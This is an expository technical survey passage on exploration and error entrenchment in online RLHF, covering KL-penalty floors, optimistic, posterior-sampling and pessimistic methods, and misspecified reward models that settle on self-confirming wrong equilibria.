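Kang's simulation used Wu and colleagues' test problem, with a true margin of at least 0.27 and η between 1 and 3. The loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, so the total levelled off. The fitted class did not satisfy the uniform margin, because it included a reward function that scores all responses equally. This suggests that the total loss may level off even without the uniform margin the theorem assumes, at least when η is small.

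### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that the true reward is in the model class, that the fitting is exact, that good responses have non-negligible probability under the reference policy, that η is moderate, and that the reference policy stays fixed. Strong optimisation violates the assumption that η is moderate and makes the learner depend on rarer responses. Resetting the reference policy to the latest policy has the same effect over several rounds. At any η, the true reward can be outside the model class and the fitting can be inexact.

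If the true reward is outside the model class, more varied data cannot remove all of the error, and the best available approximation depends on which responses people compare. (This is misspecification, which needs its own treatment.)

Exact fitting requires maximum likelihood to find the best reward model in the whole class, which training a neural network does not guarantee. It also requires the policy to equal π_r for the current reward estimate. PPO only approximates π_r, so the policy may give some responses far less often than the floor of e^(−η) times the reference policy's rate. A decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens removes that floor altogether.

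#### Rare good responses

The assumption about good responses fails even in tiny problems. Suppose response A has reward 0 and response B has reward 1, and the reference policy gives B with probability e^(−η/2). At η = 20 that is about 1 in 22,000, yet the optimal policy gives B more than 99.99% of the time. A learner that starts from the reference policy needs about 11,000 comparisons before it can expect to see B once. Until then it compares A with A and falls short by about 0.5 in every round. At η = 40, it needs about 240 million comparisons.

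One unlucky label can make matters much worse. Annotators in this example prefer A to B 27% of the time. Suppose one does so the first time B appears, at η = 20, and the only candidate rewards put B either 1 point above A or 1 point below. The fitted reward then ranks B below A, and the policy's odds of giving B fall by a factor of e²⁰ compared with the reference policy. If one response in each pair comes from the reference policy, B appears again after about 22,000 comparisons. If both come from the current policy, it takes about 5 trillion comparisons.

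Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this failure in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They consider online DPO with two possible responses. For any η above about 11.5, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds falls short by at least 1/8. At η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds. The same holds when the learner collects comparisons in large batches. Xie and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, where a model is unlikely to produce something both new and correct by chance.

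This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound, since e^(2η) is far larger than e^(η/8) and the two results describe different ranges of η. Only some rare responses matter. The optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^η, so it hardly uses responses whose probability under the reference policy is far below e^(−η). The responses that matter are rare enough for the learner to miss but common enough for the optimal policy to use heavily. The range of such probabilities widens exponentially as η grows.

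#### How large is a moderate η?

The answer depends only on η multiplied by the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a range of 1 means that annotators prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time. If they do so 99.3% of the time, the range is 5, and η = 2 corresponds to η = 10 in the table. An η that looks moderate may therefore be well outside the values for which the theory is informative.

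Wang, Hong and Wang compare their bound for the greedy method with the best bound for an optimistic method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. The greedy bound is smaller roughly when e^(2η) log T is less than the eluder dimension. With T = 5,000 rounds and an eluder dimension of 1,000, this holds when η is below about 2.4. These are upper bounds, so the methods' actual performance may cross at a different point.

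They also ran both methods with numerical rewards on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, for values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η. At large η, its policy could stay concentrated on poor responses, and the optimistic method had lower regret. With a strong penalty, the optimistic method's bonus increases regret because it makes the learner try uncertain responses that ordinary sampling would have covered anyway.

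When η is large enough, no method can keep regret logarithmic in T. Ji and colleagues prove this for K unrelated responses with noisy numerical rewards. Regret is at least of order ηK log T under a strong penalty, and at least of order √(KT) once η exceeds about √(T/K). For 100 responses and a million rounds, that threshold is about 100. Above it, the problem behaves like an ordinary bandit, and the penalty no longer provides enough exploration by itself.

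#### Moving the reference policy

Restarting each round of iterated RLHF from the latest policy does not weaken the bound if the penalty still refers to the original reference policy. If the penalty refers to the latest policy instead, the exponents add up. After k rounds with reward estimates r₁, …, r_k, the policy is

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(η(r₁ + … + r_k)),

and the floor on its ratio to the original reference policy falls from e^(−η) to e^(−kη). Twenty rounds at η = 1 can move the policy as far as one round at η = 20.

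Such a loop can produce incomplete learning. Suppose a response starts with a probability of 1%, and the reward model underrates it so much that this probability falls by a factor of e each round. With 1,000 sampled responses per round, it appears about 10 times in the first round and about 16 times in total, however long training continues. If those appearances do not correct the estimate, later rounds almost certainly will not. With a fixed reference policy and η = 1, the response would keep appearing at least 3 or 4 times per 1,000 samples.

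Keeping a penalty towards the original reference policy is safer but does not solve the problem of rare responses, even when each round collects new data from the updated policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that keeps this penalty and also keeps each update close to the previous policy, in a setting where preferences need not come from a reward function. The paper constructs a case in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy stays a constant distance from the optimum for T rounds of n comparisons, as long as 4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(η/4). With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and η = 100, this condition holds for up to about 1.8 million rounds.

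### Other penalties than KL

The exponential floor comes from the KL divergence, and other penalties change it. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace KL with the average, under the reference policy, of f(π/π_ref) for a convex function f. For suitable f, the optimal policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · h(η(r(x, y) − λ(x))),

where h is the inverse function of the derivative f′, and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For KL, h is an exponential. The table shows the smallest and largest values of π/π_ref that this formula allows at η = 10 with rewards in [0, 1].

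| Penalty | f(t) | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
| KL plus chi-squared | t log t + (t − 1)² | 0.0003 | 5.2 |
| Forward KL | −log t | 0.09 | No limit from η |
| Chi-squared alone | (t − 1)² | 0 | 6 |

Forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, has a floor of 1/(1 + η) instead of e^(−η). No response becomes very rare compared with the reference policy, but a good response can become common however rare it was. If one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the optimal policy at η = 10 gives it at least 90% of the time, even if the reference policy gives it once in a billion. The learner then has to find it. Chi-squared alone lets the policy drop a response completely, which removes the floor, and the 2026 theory excludes it. (The formula for that case needs the ratio cut off at zero.)

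The 2026 paper proves regret of order log T for an optimistic method under any of the allowed penalties. The bound includes a constant that is 1 for KL, below 1 for KL plus chi-squared, and at least 1 for forward KL, where it is the largest factor by which the policy raises any response's probability. That factor can be very large when good responses are rare.

A second method samples a response more often if a small change in its estimated reward would change its probability a lot. That sensitivity is proportional to π_ref times the derivative of h. Under a KL penalty, h is the exponential, which is its own derivative, so the rule gives exactly the greedy policy. Greedy sampling therefore already directs comparisons to the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors. Under other penalties, the two policies differ. The full method also mixes in pairs tilted towards high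 and low estimated rewards, in case the estimate is badly wrong. Its final shortfall falls as 1/T once T is large enough.

In simulations with ten responses and a 25-dimensional reward model, the sensitivity-based method did best, but greedy sampling was competitive. The paper gives no guarantee for greedy sampling under these other penalties. Wang, Hong and Wang report that Lee and colleagues proved in 2026 that greedy sampling has polylogarithmic regret under a class of strongly convex penalties, for preferences with a particular bilinear form. That result also assumes that the features are well covered.

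## How can a learner deliberately explore its uncertainty about the reward?

Greedy sampling explores only as much as the reference policy and η allow, and under strong optimisation a good response can go untried for millions of rounds. To do better, a learner needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty and a rule for using it to choose which pairs to label. Exact dual control is infeasible for a language model, so practical methods use simpler rules, such as adding a bonus for uncertainty or drawing a reward function at random from the learner's belief about the reward.

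### Why uncertainty about a difference is what counts

A label depends only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses with the same expected reward. A and B are poems, and C is prose. No annotator has yet compared verse with prose, so the part of the reward that reflects how much people like verse is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2. Each response's reward also has its own separate uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

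| Pair | Uncertainty about each reward | Uncertainty about the difference | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.01 and 2.01 | 0.28 | 0.014 bits |
| A and C | 2.01 and 0.2 | 2.02 | 0.34 bits |

A learner that picks the two responses with the most uncertain rewards compares A with B. But the value of verse contributes equally to both rewards and cancels out, so the learner learns almost nothing about it from the label. Comparing A with C gives more than 20 times as much information.

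When the reward is linear in known features, the uncertainty about a pair with feature difference z is proportional to √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma that limits how often this square root can be large, so a learner that keeps choosing uncertain pairs eventually runs out of them. With 100 features, λ = 1 and every z of length at most 1, the square root can exceed 0.5 for at most about 2,300 comparisons, however long training lasts.

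### A second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues use this measure in an algorithm that trains two policies. The main policy is the greedy policy for the current reward estimate. The second, called the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair and maximises the uncertainty about the difference between its responses and the main policy's. A constraint keeps the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy, divided by η, below this uncertainty, so the enhancer moves further away only where the uncertainty is large enough. The enhancer's responses can be poor, because the algorithm is judged only on the main policy's shortfall.

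They prove that some round's main policy comes within ε of the optimum after about d²κ²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and κ is the penalty for lopsided pairs from the earlier discussion of excitation. The guarantee doesn't need a starting dataset with good coverage. But κ² is about 23,000 if reward gaps can reach 5. With 100 features, the theorem also requires about 650 rounds, which would take more than 12 years at a week per round.

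The algorithm also can't be run as written on a neural network, because the network's uncertainty has no closed form. Xiong and colleagues describe substitutes that developers already use. Llama 2's developers varied the sampling temperature, and others use the best of n responses as the second response in each pair. Best-of-8 sampling moves at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the main policy. These methods make the two responses differ, but they don't measure the reward model's uncertainty about the difference.

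### Optimism as one extra term

An optimistic learner treats uncertain responses as being as good as the data allow. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns more reward, and if not, the next labels correct it. Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put this into the reward fit itself. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood(r) + α J\*(r),

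where J\*(r) is the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective if r is true. Kumar and Becker's remedy for incomplete learning in adaptive control has the same form. Preferences add one complication. Raising every reward by 10 raises J\* by 10 without changing the likelihood, so the maximisation would run off to infinity. VPO therefore measures J\* relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy.

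Xie and colleagues get a similar effect by adding one term to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses the formula for the optimal policy to write each reward difference as a difference in log(π/π_ref), divided by η, and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The new term follows from the same formula. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, a few lines of algebra give

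J\*(r) − E_ref[r] = −(1/η) E_ref[log π_r(y | x)] + constant,

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Being optimistic thus amounts to making the reference policy's responses less likely. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, draws one response in each pair from the reference policy and adds α times the sum of those responses' log-probabilities to the loss that DPO minimises.

This fixes the failure in the earlier example, where η = 20 and the reference policy gives B, the better of two responses, once in 22,000 samples. The first pair is almost certainly A against A. DPO's loss for two identical responses is log 2 under any policy, so ordinary online DPO learns nothing from this pair. XPO's extra term is α log π(A), which the policy can lower only by giving A less often. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most optimistic reward function puts B one point above A, and the next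 policy gives B more than 99.99% of the time. If B had been the worse response, annotators would now prefer A when comparing the two.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy even when the reference policy doesn't cover good responses. Li and Yan give the regret of XPO and VPO as order √T, multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the reward range or with η times that range.

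Another approach is to reward novelty. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses a bonus of about 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has seen a response to a prompt. A language model rarely repeats a long response exactly, so the method estimates N with a network that predicts coin flips. Each time a response appears, the learner flips a fixed number of coins, records each result as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the prompt and response. For a response seen N times, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its N results, which typically has a size of about 1/√N. This is about 1 after one appearance and 0.1 after a hundred. Because the network generalises, seeing one response also lowers the bonus for similar ones. But the bonus is calculated for each response separately, so both poems in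 the verse example would earn a large one even though comparing them would be nearly useless.

### Comparing with the wrong opponent

Li and Yan found that VPO can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose response A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, the reference policy gives each equally often, and the calibration policy gives A more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include A, so the labels put no limits on A's reward. VPO measures value relative to the calibration policy, which mostly gives A, so the most optimistic reward function assigns A the lowest possible reward and B or C the highest. The next policy then almost never gives A, and the learner keeps comparing B with C even though its main uncertainty is about A.

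If η times the largest possible reward is 10, Li and Yan's bound implies that, with probability at least 16%, the policy falls short by at least ½ for about 11,000 rounds. If the product is 20, this rises to about 240 million rounds.

XPO avoids this trap by drawing one response from the reference policy, but that can produce comparisons that are too easy. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy nearly always gives response A, which has reward 0. The good responses are B, with reward 10, and C, with reward 8. Both beat A more than 99.9% of the time, so the labels barely help to tell B and C apart. If the reference policy gives B and C once each in 10,000 samples, the shortfall stays at or above 0.01 for 10,000 rounds with probability at least 1/64. These lower bounds are small, so this example is a much weaker objection than the first.

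*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factors to the same cause. An error in a predicted preference is divided by the slope of the logistic function to give an error in reward, and that slope shrinks exponentially as the reward gap between the two responses grows. Suppose the current policy's response is 5 points below the best one. Against an opponent 1 point worse than the current response, the current response wins 73% of the time and the best one 99.8%, a difference of 27 percentage points. Against an opponent 5 points worse than the current response, they win 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, so the same 5-point shortfall changes the win rate by less than one percentage point.

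Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps the opponent close to the current policy by running in intervals and using the policy from each interval to generate the second response in the next. It also replaces the optimistic bonus on reward with one on the predicted win rate against the opponent. The key lemma shows that, for responses at most 1 point better than the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win rate, where R is the reward range. With R = 10, that factor is 200, compared with about 22,000 for e^R. With R = 5 the two are about equal, so the improvement matters mainly when some responses are overwhelmingly better than others, as with questions that have one correct answer. Xie and colleagues had asked whether any efficient algorithm could avoid the exponential factor, and SE-POPO was the first to do so.

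Li and Yan's own fix also updates the opponent: it compares responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, and recalibrates the bonus each round. In the notation used here, the regret is of order

T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

with no exponential factors. The exponent is 0.52 at η = 10 and 0.67 at η = 1, but 0.92 at η = 0.1, where regret grows almost in proportion to T. The guarantee is thus strongest under strong optimisation, where greedy sampling's guarantee is weakest. Li and Yan prove it only for a fixed list of responses with no prompts.

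### Bonuses that depend on the data

VPO, XPO and SE-POPO compute their bonuses from averages over responses and do not track which differences the past comparisons have covered. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that does track them. DEPO represents each response by 512 features from a frozen language model, accumulates Σ over past pairs, and adds a multiple of √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) to the estimated reward gap inside the sigmoid of the bonus.

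The implementation applies this bonus to stored pairs, where it is a fixed number, so it affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid. If the policy has made a response much less likely, so that the sigmoid's argument is −3 before the bonus, an uncertainty of 2 makes the upward push on that response about four times as strong. This helps responses that the policy made unlikely after little evidence. If the argument is 0, the same uncertainty weakens the push.

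The case for the method rests on the experiments, because the theory adds less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues bound a form of regret measured in win rates. Their general bound on the regret from exploration is of order d√T, with a factor exponential in the reward scale. When the pairs have a variance of at least γ in every direction, the bound has √(dT/γ) in place of d√T. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that z has length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d, and the second rate is never better than the first.

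These experiments trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using a preference model instead of annotators. A separate experiment trained a coding model on test results. POPO is Chen and colleagues' bonus on win rates.

| Measure | Before training | Online DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 10.2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Win rate on held-out prompts | – | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
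| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 71.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium problems | 3.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from online training itself. On AlpacaEval, plain DPO gains about 26 points and the best exploration bonus adds about 5 more. The gaps in held-out win rate are not much larger than the reported variation of about half a point.

DEPO collected more varied data than plain DPO. The ten strongest directions in feature space accounted for 59% of the variation in its pairs, compared with 69% for plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues also tested which policies should generate the two responses in a pair. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy. This agrees with the objection to easy comparisons.

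### Drawing reward functions from the belief

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the bonus with a random draw. The learner draws one reward function from its belief and chooses the response with the highest reward under that function. It therefore tries each response roughly in proportion to the chance that the response is optimal.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, approximated the learner's belief about the reward with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input and returns a different plausible reward for each value of it. They built it from ten small networks on top of the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a language model. Training pulled each small network toward its own random starting weights, so the ten tended to agree where there were many comparisons and to differ elsewhere.

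Such an ensemble can distinguish disagreement among annotators from the model's own uncertainty about what they prefer, which a single score can't do. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to annotators splitting evenly over a pair of responses. Another assigns half its probability to 10% of them preferring the first response and half to 90%. Both predict the next label with 50% confidence, but the first model gives a 50% chance that two labels on the pair will agree, and the second gives 82%. Only the second model would learn about annotators' preferences from a label on this pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the ensemble could make this distinction by scoring its joint predictions of several labels. It did much better than an ordinary reward model, although the two were about equally good at predicting single labels.

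In double Thompson sampling, the learner generates 100 candidate responses, picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response that member ranks first. It then draws more members until one ranks a different response first, and that becomes the second response. If six members rank A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first, the learner compares A with B about 71% of the time. A response that no member ranks first can appear only after 30 failed attempts to find a different second response.

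The experiment used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and sent 32 queries at a time to a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro. The researchers measured progress by having the learned reward model pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses and comparing that pick with an ordinary Nano response on 2,048 new prompts. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 ordinary sampling queries with about a tenth as many. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which favoured high-scoring responses, performed much worse than double Thompson sampling.

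For example, on one prompt, the simulated annotator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average prediction sometimes fell below 50%, but the upper end of its range stayed above 50%, so the learner remained uncertain and eventually corrected the error. The method without uncertainty estimates settled on the wrong response, as in incomplete learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues give no regret bound for the neural network version. Their experiment also tests only half of the RLHF loop, because the language model that generated the candidates never changed.

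### Choosing pairs and annotators by information gain

A rule called infomax uses the same ensemble to choose pairs directly. It sends the annotator the pair of candidates on which the members' predicted preferences vary most. Unlike Thompson sampling, it ignores whether either response could be the best. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, it did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor.

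*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless built on infomax, and this time the language model was trained too. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 networks was used to choose which pair to label. After every 64 labels, the algorithm updated the reward model and the policy. When a prompt asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" against "neutral", and the least informative was two ways of answering "positive".

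With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, the system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. That tenfold reduction includes the benefit of updating the policy online, so exploration accounts for only part of it. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. This projection is far less well supported than the tenfold figure, because the training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, and the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of about 5,000. Infomax did better here, probably because the candidates came from an improving policy, which gave it fewer poor responses to waste labels on.

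Information gain can also guide the choice of annotator. Suppose a careful annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and a careless one picks at random 40% of the time. On a nearly even pair, the careful annotator's label provides 0.25 units of information about the reward gap and the careless one's provides 0.09, so the careful label is worth up to 2.8 times the price. This assumes that both annotators have the same tastes. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, two labels for the same pair agree only about 62% of the time, and they attribute most of this variation to differences between people. If tastes differ, choosing the most informative annotators also changes whose reward the model learns.

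### Pessimism for the released policy

A learner can also be pessimistic, subtracting its uncertainty from the estimated reward so that the policy gains nothing from scores that rest on little data. VPO does this for fixed datasets by reversing the sign of its extra term. Xiong and colleagues describe another version, which trains five reward models and subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores from the mean score. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this considerably reduced overoptimisation.

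Xiong and colleagues prove a bound for pessimism with a fixed dataset and linear rewards. The learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most about twice the uncertainty about how that other policy's average features differ from a chosen baseline. The data therefore only need to cover a good policy, not every bad one. If the baseline is the reference policy's average features, then with high probability the learned policy is no worse than the reference policy, no matter how poor the coverage is.

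A pessimistic policy behaves like a cautious controller in control theory, and it risks the turn-off phenomenon. Suppose the established response A has an accurately known reward of 1, and five reward models give an unfamiliar response B scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a mean and variance of 2. The reference policy produces A and B equally often, η = 5, and each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with A.

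| Rule for scoring B | Score | Comparisons of B with A in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | 0 | 7 |
| Mean | 2 | 993 |
| Mean plus variance | 4 | More than 999 |

The pessimistic policy protects users if B is really as bad as the lowest score, but if B's reward is really 2, the policy rarely produces the comparisons that would show it.

A developer can avoid this conflict by using two policies. An exploring policy generates responses for annotators, while a pessimistic policy, fitted to all the labels so far, serves users. In the example, about 1,000 comparisons of B with A would measure a gap of 1 point with a standard error of about 0.07. The uncertainty penalty would then nearly vanish, and the released policy would switch to B without users having been exposed to the exploring policy. Xiong and colleagues prove guarantees for exploration and pessimism separately, but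 not for this combined loop. Using two policies also requires a separate supply of annotations. In a product loop like Meta's, where the deployed model's conversations become the training data, releasing a pessimistic policy would limit what the next reward model can learn.

### What probing costs

An uncertainty bonus is as large for an untested harmful response as for an untested helpful one. Annotators may therefore have to read harmful responses during training, and users may see them during deployment and act on bad advice. Filtering the candidates before the learner chooses a pair reduces this risk, but the reward model then gets no labels for the responses the filter removes, so its scores for them remain uncertain.

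Some apparent harms of exploration may have other causes. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all four methods lost accuracy in the second round on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers suggest that exploration pushed the models into uncertain regions. However, plain DPO, which has no exploration bonus, lost the most, about 2.1 points compared with 0.6 for DEPO.

Poor uncertainty estimates are harder to notice. The members of an ensemble usually share the same underlying language model. If its features barely distinguish a correct proof from one with a subtle error, all the members will give the two similar scores. Their agreement then looks like certainty, so the learner has no reason to request a label. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the ensemble's networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters, and training them doesn't change the shared features. The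 researchers list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

A learner can also use up labels on novelty that doesn't affect which response is best, since a response can always use a stranger format or a rarer dialect. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight on their bonus, the held-out win rate fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as plain DPO, and the average reward dropped well below DPO's. Oddly, cutting the weight to a tenth also gave worse results than using no bonus. Some of the measured benefit may therefore depend on tuning the weight, which also requires labels.

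## When does the feedback loop entrench errors in the reward model?

Exploration uses up labels, so it helps to know which errors the loop corrects without exploration. Overrated responses get many comparisons and underrated ones get few, and the size of that difference depends on η.

### Overrated and underrated responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy generates each a third of the time. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C, the best response, a score of 0. The policy then generates A, B and C with odds of 1 : e^(0.5η) : 1. At η = 10, it generates C 0.66% of the time, whereas the optimal policy under the true rewards would generate it 99.3% of the time. If the policy generates both responses in each pair, the chance that a pair compares C with A or B is 2 × 0.0066 × 0.9934, or 1.3%.

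Suppose instead that the reward model scores B and C correctly but scores A at 1, an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

| Error | η | How often the policy gives that response | Comparisons of it with another, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C scored 0 instead of 1 | 10 | 0.66% | 13 |
| C scored 0 instead of 1 | 20 | 0.0045% | 0.09 |
| A scored 1 instead of 0 | 10 | 49.8% | 500 |
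| A scored 1 instead of 0 | 20 | 50% | 500 |

When the reward model overrates A, almost all of the informative pairs compare A with C. The reward model scores the two equally, but annotators prefer C 73% of the time. With 500 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.1, so one round is enough to expose the error.

When it underrates C at η = 10, the 13 comparisons measure the gap between C and B with a standard error of about 0.6, and the error in that gap is 1. This is weak evidence, but the correction speeds up once it starts. If the labels raise C's score from 0 to 0.3, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 209 comparisons of C. At η = 20 the developer waits about 11,000 pairs for a single comparison, and that label goes against C 38% of the time. (Taking one response in each pair from the reference policy would bring C into about a third of the comparisons at either η.)

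In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the same asymmetry for features of responses. They warn that errors can then accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse responses.

A second obstacle is that fixing the reward model does not by itself fix the policy. Reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of responses that the policy has sampled, and at η = 20 the policy in the example gives C on average once in 22,000 samples. If the developer corrects C's score and continues training from that policy, 10,000 samples have a 36% chance of containing C. The developer can avoid this delay by restarting from the reference policy.

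The feedback loop is less likely to entrench errors when the reward model overrates responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under some local conditions, a policy update that overoptimises the reward model also raises the reward model's expected loss, so maximising the score produces hard examples for the reward model to train on.

But this correction needs labels from outside the loop. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies training in which the policy's own answers determine the reward. For example, if 60% of a policy's answers to a math problem share the same mistake, a reward for agreeing with the majority goes to the mistaken answers. When the rewards came from a single policy, errors in the reward accumulated and increasingly favored wrong answers.

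### When no reward model in the class is right

So far, we have assumed that some setting of the reward model matches the true reward, and asked only whether the data will include the comparisons needed to find it. Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a setting exists. People's judgments depend on context that the stored response does not contain. Annotators also disagree (studies report agreement rates of 63% to 77%), yet a single reward function has to represent all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats reward hacking in general as decision-making under misspecification.

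A misspecified reward model can't match the true reward on every response, so its training data determine where it is most accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses with the one that best fits the current policy's. The two generally differ even with unlimited labels, so a reward model trained only on the starting policy's responses may never lead to the best policy.

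They propose to reweight the old comparisons instead of buying new ones. Each comparison of y⁺ with y⁻ gets the weight

π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / [π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x)],

where π₁ is the policy that generated the pair and π is the current one. With unlimited data this gives the same fit as fresh labels. In experiments on summarisation and chat it beat standard RLHF, but the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal policy's weights can reach e^(2η), which is about 22,000 at η = 5.

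The reward model is fitted to responses from the current policy, which was trained using the previous reward model. Can the policy and the reward model become consistent with each other while both are wrong?

### Policies and beliefs that confirm each other

Economists have studied this question for people who learn with a wrong model of the world. Esponda and Pouzo defined the central concept in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). Suppose a learner considers a set Θ of models, each of which predicts a distribution of outcomes for every action. For an action a, the best-fitting models are

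Θ̂(a) = argmin over p in Θ of KL(p\*\_a ‖ p_a),

where p\*\_a is the true distribution of outcomes under a and p_a is the model's prediction. The action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best action under some belief that puts all its probability on Θ̂(a). Nothing in the definition requires these models to be right about any other action. If Θ contains the truth, the best-fitting models predict the outcomes of a exactly, as in the closed-loop identification that Borkar and Varaiya described. If it does not, they can be wrong even about a.

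*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives an example in which a seller produces a = 1 or 2 units and earns a(4.5 − a − y), where y is a rival's output, also 1 or 2. The rival sees the seller's choice first, then produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, and 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller wrongly believes that the rival chooses without seeing the seller's choice.

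Producing 2 units earns 2.33 on average, and producing 1 earns 1.83. But a seller who always produces 1 sees an average rival output of 1.67 and expects it to stay there. The seller therefore expects to earn only 1.67 by switching to 2, and stays at 1. Even a patient seller has no reason to experiment, because its wrong model implies that both actions are equally informative about the rival.

They prove that, for any discount factor, if a Bayesian learner's actions converge, they converge to a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, an action that stays optimal whichever of the best-fitting models the learner currently favours. Conversely, if an action is strictly best under every belief over its best-fitting models, the learner's actions converge to it with high probability when the initial beliefs are close enough to those models. If the learner also thinks that actions do not affect outcomes, every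 such action has a positive probability of being the final one from any initial belief with the same support. The seller thinks this, and both of its outputs meet the "strictly best" condition, so it could settle on either one.

The actions need not converge. In another of their examples, a monopolist thinks that customers' valuations are uniform either on 0 to 8 or on 2 to 10, when they are uniform on 3 to 7. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The two models predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally badly, and the monopolist's belief drifts between them. After a run of poor sales, the monopolist favours the lower range and cuts the price to 4. Three quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the monopolist returns to that model and a price of 5.

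#### A reward model that penalises length

The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose a question has a terse answer, a half-finished explanation and a full explanation, with lengths 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 1, 0 and 2. The reward model has a single weight w and scores each answer at w times its length. No value of w fits the true rewards, because they fall and then rise as length increases. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and η = 5. In every round, the developer fits w to unlimited comparisons from the latest policy.

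This loop has two stable values of w. At w = 2.00, the policy gives the full explanation more than 99.9% of the time. At w = −0.95, it gives the terse answer 99.1% of the time, the half-finished one 0.9%, and the full one about once in 13,000 samples, so nearly every informative pair compares the terse answer with the half-finished one. The reward model predicts that annotators prefer the terse answer in 72% of these comparisons, and the actual rate is 73%. It therefore looks very accurate on fresh comparisons, even though the policy earns an average reward of 0.99 when it could earn almost 2.

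The starting weight determines which of the two resting points the loop reaches. Suppose the developer inherits a reward model with w = −0.5 from a product whose users liked brevity. The next rounds give −0.60, −0.73 and −0.85, and the weight settles at −0.95. It settles there from any starting weight below about −0.37, and at 2.00 from any above it. At η = 1 the wrong resting point does not exist, because the policy still gives full explanations often enough to affect the fit.

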